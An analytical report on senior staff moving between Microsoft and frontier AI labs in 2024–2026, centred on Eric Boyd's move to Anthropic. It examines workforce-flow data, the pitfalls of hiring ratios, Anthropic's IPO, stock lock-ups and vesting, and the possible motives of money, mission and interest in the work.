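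Boyd wasn't the first senior person to go from Microsoft to Anthropic in 2026. In January, Anthropic announced that Irina Ghose, a former managing director of Microsoft India, would lead its business in India.

| Date | Person | Old job at Microsoft | New job | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sébastien Bubeck | Vice president, generative AI research | OpenAI, research | Reuters |
| April 2025 | Roger Yu | Vice president of engineering, Azure AI Core | Google, senior director of engineering | CRN |
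| January 2026 | Irina Ghose | Managing director, Microsoft India | Anthropic, head of the Indian business | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Eric Boyd | Head of the AI Platform | Anthropic, head of infrastructure | Haranas |

Other senior people have left without a known destination. Microsoft dissolved AI Frontiers, a research group of about 50 people, after moving it into Suleyman's division. *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the group's leader, John Langford, left with several of the founding researchers. Langford wrote that the division's leaders wanted more data and computing power, while his group wanted to look for better designs. Some of these researchers may still join a frontier lab.

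Stiffler (2026) reports in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Lee, a former head of Microsoft Research, announced his departure in the same week as Roslansky. Neither is known to have joined a frontier lab, and Millward reports that Roslansky hadn't named his next job.

Of the 25 executives on CRN's list who left Microsoft, none went to OpenAI or Anthropic. Four went to Google, two to Oracle, and others to Amazon, Salesforce, Cisco, SAP and Stripe. One now runs the Boys & Girls Clubs of Metro Atlanta. CRN gave extra weight to people who left for a major competitor, so it would probably have included a move to OpenAI or Anthropic if it had found one. But the list stops around September 2025, and many of the people on it worked in sales or finance, where the labs had fewer senior jobs at the time.

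### Do researchers and infrastructure leaders go different ways?

One might expect researchers to move to Microsoft and infrastructure leaders to move to the labs. Microsoft could already run other companies' models for a huge number of customers, but it had not trained a leading model of its own. Anthropic was in the opposite position, so each company would want the people the other had plenty of.

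The roster only loosely supports the idea that researchers join Microsoft while infrastructure leaders leave it for frontier labs. The Ai2 recruits are mostly researchers, and nobody who ran infrastructure at a frontier lab is known to have taken a similar job at Microsoft. But Bubeck and Langford were researchers who left Microsoft, and Subramanya and Sadovsky were senior engineers who joined it. Boyd is the only example of an infrastructure leader leaving for a frontier lab, unless any job at Google counts, in which case Yu is a second.

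The labs also had few infrastructure executives for Microsoft to recruit. Anthropic, for example, had only about 300 employees at the end of 2023. The lack of known moves in that direction may reflect the labs' size more than anyone's preferences.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that labs increasingly need managers from large companies. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that the frontier labs' mix of jobs had come to resemble that of big technology companies, especially in sales, marketing and design. Human resources and recruiting made up 9.2% of the labs' staff, finance 5.1% and legal work 2.3%, all higher shares than at the big companies. A lab with a growing sales force and customers who expect reliable service has more use for someone like Ghose or Boyd than a small research group does. However, SignalFire did not measure where the labs found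 their managers.

Langford's departure also suggests that researchers shouldn't be treated as one group, because Microsoft could be gaining one kind while losing another. By his account, Microsoft AI still wanted people to train models but was less interested in those who mainly looked for alternatives to current designs.

### Anthropic's other infrastructure hires

In 2026, Anthropic hired several people with experience of very large computing systems, including Boyd. The table lists the best-known of them, along with Andrej Karpathy, a researcher.

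| Month (2026) | Person | Earlier job | Work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Tim Hughes | Chief development officer, Stack Infrastructure | Energy, leasing and land |
| April | Eric Boyd | Head of the AI Platform, Microsoft | Head of infrastructure |
| May | Ross Nordeen | Co-founder, xAI | Compute |
| May | Andrej Karpathy | Founder, Eureka Labs | Pretraining, the first stage of training a model |
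| August | Amir Salek | Head of Google's TPU business until 2022 | Compute team |
| October | John M. Wilson | Head of data-centre design, Google | Exact role unclear |

Haranas covers the first four. The entries for Salek and Wilson come from Deccan Chronicle and Udinmwen.

Apart from Karpathy, the table lists five infrastructure hires, and only Boyd came from Microsoft. Two had worked for Google, although Salek had left four years earlier. The pattern therefore isn't specific to Microsoft.

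All five had built or run computing systems at a scale that few organisations have reached, but not all of them came from large cloud companies. Hughes came from Stack Infrastructure, which develops data centres for other companies, and had spent more than eight years at Meta, which builds them mainly for its own products. Nordeen's experience was at Tesla and xAI. None of the five is known to have come directly from Amazon, which runs the largest cloud business.

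The five hires' skills hardly overlap. Hughes finds land and electricity, while Salek delivered the first seven generations of Google's TPUs. Boyd is the only one known mainly for running a service that outside customers used to access AI models. Anthropic seems to have hired them for different needs, and Microsoft was an obvious place to look for someone with Boyd's experience.

Google has probably supplied many more people than Microsoft overall. Keenable's *More than half of the 39 people who left Google for Anthropic* (2026) names 39 people who made that move between January and early September 2026. Nine worked in sales and partnerships or in infrastructure, energy and chips. Keenable is an automated tool that compiles lists from news stories and professional profiles, and it doesn't seem to have checked the entries with the people concerned, so the number is best treated as a rough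 indication. There is no similar list for Microsoft, and the less prominent people who left it may have attracted less attention.

### What the workforce data cover

Several firms use public career profiles to estimate moves between employers. Their estimates cover thousands of people, so one well-known person's move hardly affects the results. But the coverage of executives is poor, and most published figures don't include Microsoft.

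The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), whose database covers more than 650 million people and 80 million organisations. About eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI engineers as eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, but the ratio doesn't account for OpenAI having more engineers. If OpenAI had three times as many, each of its engineers would have been only about 2.7 times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to move to OpenAI.

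According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire also found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic probably hired fewer than 300 people in that period, given its size at the time. If it hired 200, the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind would be four people.

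In August 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported newer and more precise figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan doesn't say how many of the remaining 40% went to Microsoft, but Zeki's founder named Microsoft's superintelligence team among the rivals taking recruits from DeepMind in Europe.

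Zeki excluded managers and executives. Boyd would not appear in its data, and neither would most of the people in the tables above.

Both firms also compared how many people each company hired with how many it lost. OODA Loop summarised SignalFire's figures for engineers.

| People hired for each one lost | SignalFire's figures (2025) | Zeki's figures (2025 unless noted) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 |
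| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google | 1.17 | About 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

The two firms agree on the order but not on the size of the differences, and their figures for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. They counted different jobs, and Zeki's narrower group probably includes more of the people Anthropic was trying hardest to recruit and keep. A single ratio for Anthropic can therefore mislead if it is quoted without the definition behind it.

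Microsoft appears in one count of where OpenAI's staff came from, which Business Insider based on data from Live Data Technologies, a workforce-tracking firm, according to TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026). Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline* reports that Google supplied about a quarter of OpenAI's hires over three years, and that Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together supplied nearly half. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 to more than 4,000 employees in that time, so it must have hired at least 3,000 people. Slightly under a quarter of them, perhaps 700, came from Meta, Apple and Microsoft.

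The summaries don't separate those three companies, but if only a fifth of the 700 came from Microsoft, about 140 people moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. The roster above names one of them, Bubeck. The count covers employees in general, so it doesn't show how many of the 140 were senior.

SignalFire's 2026 edition doesn't show how many people moved between named companies. It puts the yearly departure rate for engineers at about 9%, mainly at large technology companies. At that rate, a company with 80,000 engineers would lose about 7,200 a year, so even 100 departures to frontier labs would be a small part of its normal turnover.

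### Why a ratio of moves can mislead

If 20 people move in one year from a firm of 200,000 to a firm of 5,000, and 5 people move the other way, the raw ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of the small firm. But the small firm has lost 0.1% of its staff to the large one, while the large firm has lost 0.01% to the small one. An employee of the small firm was therefore ten times as likely to make the switch.

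Microsoft and Anthropic are even further apart in size. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in mid-2025, and Anthropic had around 3,000 in May 2026. If ten people moved in each direction, Anthropic would lose a share of its staff about 76 times as large as Microsoft's.

The percentages don't prove that people prefer the large firm, though, because it has far more jobs to offer. A fairer test is to ask what would happen if nobody had a preference. Suppose both firms lose 10% of their staff a year. The large firm loses 20,000 people and hires 20,000 to replace them. The small firm loses 500 but is doubling in size, so it hires 5,500.

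If leavers took openings at random, the flow from the large firm to the small one would be proportional to 20,000 leavers times 5,500 openings, and the flow back to 500 leavers times 20,000 openings. The small firm would gain 11 people from the large firm for every one it lost to it, even though nobody preferred the small firm. An actual ratio of 4 to 1 would mean the small firm was doing worse than chance.

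Real people don't choose jobs at random, and a cloud salesperson can't apply for most jobs at an AI lab. But the example shows why counts of this kind nearly always find more people joining a fast-growing company than leaving it.

Growth affects Zeki's hiring ratios in the same way. Nolan reports that Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind. If each company lost 10% of these staff a year, Anthropic would hire about 16 people for each one it lost, and DeepMind fewer than 4. The reported ratios are 22 and about 2, so growth could account for much of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that Anthropic loses a smaller share of its staff than DeepMind does.

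### Famous moves and people who stay

Lists based on news reports also tend to leave out lesser-known people, such as the engineers who keep servers running, because journalists write about people their readers have heard of. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the structure of proteins, went from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, his move made headlines around the world.

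Four of Keenable's lists cover reported moves of AI researchers since 2025, but they lead to different conclusions.

- Keenable's *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers* counts 46 moves and finds people going both ways.
- Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* counts 14, mainly into OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* counts 50, more than half of them in June and July 2025.
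- Keenable's *Since 2025, frontier-lab talent has flowed one way* has people going mainly to Meta.

The lists also differ on Microsoft. One shows two researchers moving from DeepMind to Microsoft in July 2025, and another shows four. The Financial Times put the total at about 24 over the months before. Keenable describes the list of 46 as a record of publicly reported moves, "not a census of hiring". That list also excludes data-centre managers, so it would leave out some of Anthropic's infrastructure hires.

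Dates and previous employers also make these moves hard to count. The Sina article about Suleyman is dated 11 June 2026 but reposts a story from March 2024, so a program that collects news by date could easily count him as a new arrival. Haranas presents Karpathy as a hire from OpenAI, which Karpathy helped to found, but he had been running his own small education start-up since 2024. Depending on the counting rule, his move is a loss for OpenAI, for the start-up, or for neither.

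Announced moves can also fall through. In November 2023, Nadella said that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, would join Microsoft to lead a new research team, but both were back at OpenAI within days.

The largest gap in all these lists is that they omit people who stayed. A Microsoft vice president who turns down an offer from Anthropic rarely tells a reporter, and one who never considers leaving has no decision to report. The lists therefore can't show whether Boyd was one of three senior people to leave out of ten who had the chance, or out of several hundred.

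A better method is to choose a group first and then follow everyone in it, such as the four executives whom Nadella put under Parikh when he formed CoreAI. By December 2026, Boyd had gone to a frontier lab and Liuson had retired. Neither Jason Taylor nor Tim Bozarth appears to have joined a lab. Four people are far too few to generalise from. Following all of Microsoft's corporate vice presidents would give a real departure rate, but nobody seems to have published one.

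## Why would a senior Microsoft executive join Anthropic?

An interest in the work explains what Boyd has said and done slightly better than money or a belief in Anthropic's mission does. But executives who received Anthropic stock in spring 2026 had a good chance of becoming much richer, and nothing public shows how much that mattered to him.

Boyd briefly explained his move in a LinkedIn post quoted by GeekWire. He wrote that he had enjoyed "a front row seat to the explosion of LLMs" (large language models). He found Anthropic's combination of "the absolute leading models" and a culture "committed to their mission" inspiring, and also mentioned the recent effect of Claude Code.

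Boyd's public hiring post is weak evidence of his motives, because his new and old colleagues would both read it. An executive who had moved purely for the stock would probably have written much the same thing. His praise for Anthropic's models is perhaps a little more informative than the rest, because he had spent years selling OpenAI's models and could have been polite to Anthropic without ranking its models first.

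### How much could his stock have gained?

Boyd's pay at Anthropic is not public, but he joined at a good time to receive stock. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. By 1 June it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, as Fiegerman reported in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (2026).

Suppose Anthropic gave a new executive $10 million of stock in April, priced at the February valuation of $380 billion. If the number of shares had stayed the same, the stock would have been worth about $25.4 million by June, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion.

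However, Anthropic issued new shares to the investors who put in the $65 billion. This diluted the executive's stake, because the same number of shares was now a smaller part of the company. The $965 billion included the new money, so the existing shares were worth $900 billion and the grant was worth $23.7 million. If Anthropic had also increased the number of shares by 5% through awards to other staff, the grant would have been worth about $22.6 million. Dilution therefore reduced a very large gain only slightly.

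Boyd couldn't have known in April that this would happen within two months, but he could see that Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast. As an executive who ran AI services, he was well placed to judge whether that growth would last.

Other employees' gains are a poor guide to Boyd's. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other stock awards. Together, these were worth about $235 billion at the IPO price of $83 a share. Most of the options must date from when the company was worth far less, and someone hired in April 2026 would not have received options priced near $2.91.

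Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average stake at more than $40 million, but early employees greatly raise that average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people held more than $10 million. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so nearly half probably held less than a quarter of the average.

### When can employees sell?

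Anthropic is now a public company. It confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June. On 18 November it priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share and expected trading to start on Nasdaq the next day, according to Anthropic (2026). The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, most of it for the company and a little for existing shareholders.

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, fell as low as $73.85 the following week and recovered to $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that they had closed at $119.68 by early December. An employee's 100,000 shares would have been worth $9.7 million at the first close, $7.4 million at the low and almost $12 million in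 early December.

Many employees couldn't have sold at any of those prices. Staff and other early shareholders have agreed to a lock-up, which stops them from selling for a time after the IPO. Anthropic is ending it in stages, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule.

| Date | Shares that can leave the lock-up |
|---|---|
| First trading day | Up to 315 million held by staff and by directors and officers other than the founders |
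| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |

The first release was limited to 10% of what the group held under lock-up, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Further releases follow over the next year and include shares owned by outside investors.

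Vesting probably matters more than the lock-up for someone who joined when Boyd did. Stock vests when the employee has worked long enough to own it outright. Technology companies commonly vest stock over four years, with none vesting until the end of the first year, when the employee gets a quarter of it. If Boyd has those terms, his first stock vests in April 2027, after most of the dates in the table. Three-quarters of the grant in the example would then still depend on his staying.

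Anthropic has also considered making ordinary employees sell their shares through plans that set the timing of sales in advance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. These plans protect employees from accusations of trading on inside information but make it harder to sell quickly when the price is high.

Waiting to sell stock after an IPO is risky. Shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, and The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* pointed out that this hurt staff who had kept their stock.

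### Was he already well paid?

Boyd's pay at Microsoft is not public, because the company publishes pay only for a few of its most senior executives and he wasn't among them. Chief executive Satya Nadella received $96.5 million in the fiscal year to June 2025, mostly in stock, which at least shows that Microsoft can pay its top people very well.

Anthropic's reported annual pay is lower than Microsoft's. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei received $18 million for 2025 and Daniela Amodei $16.4 million, mostly in stock and options. These figures exclude the growth of shares they already owned, the source of most of their wealth. The same would apply to Boyd on a smaller scale. Anthropic didn't need to offer him a higher salary because its stock could plausibly double in a short time. Microsoft's stock was much less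 likely to, since the company was already worth trillions of dollars.

The best objection to the money explanation is that Boyd probably already had plenty of money after nearly 17 years at Microsoft, much of that time in senior roles. He also had to give up a secure position and perhaps some unvested Microsoft stock, although new employers often make up for lost stock.

But rich people can still care about money. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to wealthy technology workers, said in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) that clients with a lot of stock often worry about what would happen if their good fortune ended. The article also reports that some researchers wanted stock in Anthropic or OpenAI before an IPO, and that some feared AI would soon do more of their work and weaken their bargaining position. Boyd isn't a researcher, but AI is taking over parts of infrastructure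 work too.

### Does Anthropic's mission explain it?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Some people join for this reason, but by August 2026 even its chief executive was reportedly unsure whether newer employees had.

In the Axios report of 3 August, one unnamed source said that Amodei had "expressed concern" about people coming for the money rather than the mission. Axios did not quote Amodei or print a reply from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) relies on that report. Its headline makes the concern sound like a public attack on the staff, though Amodei isn't known to have said anything of the kind, and the article's text is milder.

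Three weeks later Axios' AI+ newsletter repeated the claim, again citing an unnamed source, who may have been the same person. The worry is plausible, since a company with soaring stock will attract people who want the stock. But the claim is second-hand and describes a general concern. There is no reason to think Amodei had Boyd in mind, and at least 2,000 people joined Anthropic after Boyd did.

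Anthropic tries to select for commitment. Every candidate has a culture interview, and one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote anonymously that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Two former employees said Anthropic added the question later, but online posts suggest interviewers were using it by 2025, so Boyd may have faced something similar.

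It is hard to learn much from such an interview, because the right answer is fairly obvious and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. An executive with Boyd's experience could have given a good answer whatever he believed.

A stronger objection is that Anthropic may be sacrificing less for its mission than it appears to. The company refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts as a result, but the Claude app then reached the top of the American download charts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, thought the company's prospectus played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and treated the danger from AI too lightly (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Companies write prospectuses for investors, so this one may understate what people inside Anthropic believe.

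Other labs also appeal to a sense of purpose. When Meta was hiring OpenAI's researchers in 2025, Sam Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Purpose could therefore explain why someone wants to work at a frontier lab without explaining why they choose Anthropic.

The one phrase in Boyd's post is almost the only evidence that Anthropic's mission drew him there. He may well have meant it. It would be much better evidence if he had turned down a better-paid job or given up something else for that mission, but he isn't known to have done so.

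### The attraction of the work

At Microsoft, Boyd ran models that other companies had designed, but at Anthropic his engineers may have some say in the design. Anthropic was also far smaller and growing much faster, and its service often failed. Someone who likes building large systems might have found that more interesting than continuing to run one.

This fits Boyd's farewell to Microsoft, in which he described his years with language models as the most exciting of his career. It also fits what top researchers told Axios they cared about, which was computing power, influence over what their company builds and the freedom to choose their technical approach.

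Few of the executives who have moved between large technology companies and AI labs have explained their choices in detail. John Langford gave one of the clearest accounts, describing his disagreement with the leaders of Microsoft AI over the direction of research. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, in 2026, saying that the role was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. Neither case is much like Boyd's, but both people described the work they wanted and didn't mention pay or a company's mission.

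Boyd already had interesting work at Microsoft, which weakens this explanation. In some ways his new job is smaller, and Microsoft's own frontier models would have given him more to do. If he mainly wanted to be close to a leading model, OpenAI was an obvious choice, since he had spent years running its models.

### For whom can the motives be separated?

Motives are easiest to separate for people who joined Anthropic early. The company was small and had little revenue, so its stock was a gamble, and an engineer who mainly wanted money could have earned a large, safe income at Google. Mission or interest in the work better explains why they joined, although some surely hoped to get rich as well. The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which is good evidence that they care about more than money, although the remaining 20% will still make them extremely wealthy.

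Some researchers' moves suggest that money alone doesn't explain why people change labs. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, even though Google had paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought him and part of his team back from the start-up Character.ai. But OpenAI may also have made him a very large offer, so this doesn't prove that he moved for the work.

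Frequent moves are harder to explain by loyalty to one company's mission. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August. He could still believe strongly that AI is important, but he probably doesn't believe that only one lab should build it.

The motives of people who joined Anthropic in 2026 are the hardest to judge, because the same job offered valuable stock, a public purpose and work on one of the best models. Anthropic's high retention doesn't help much, since employees may stay because they believe in the mission or because their stock hasn't vested. Boyd's career makes it slightly more likely that he joined for the work, but the stock alone would have been a good reason to accept the offer.
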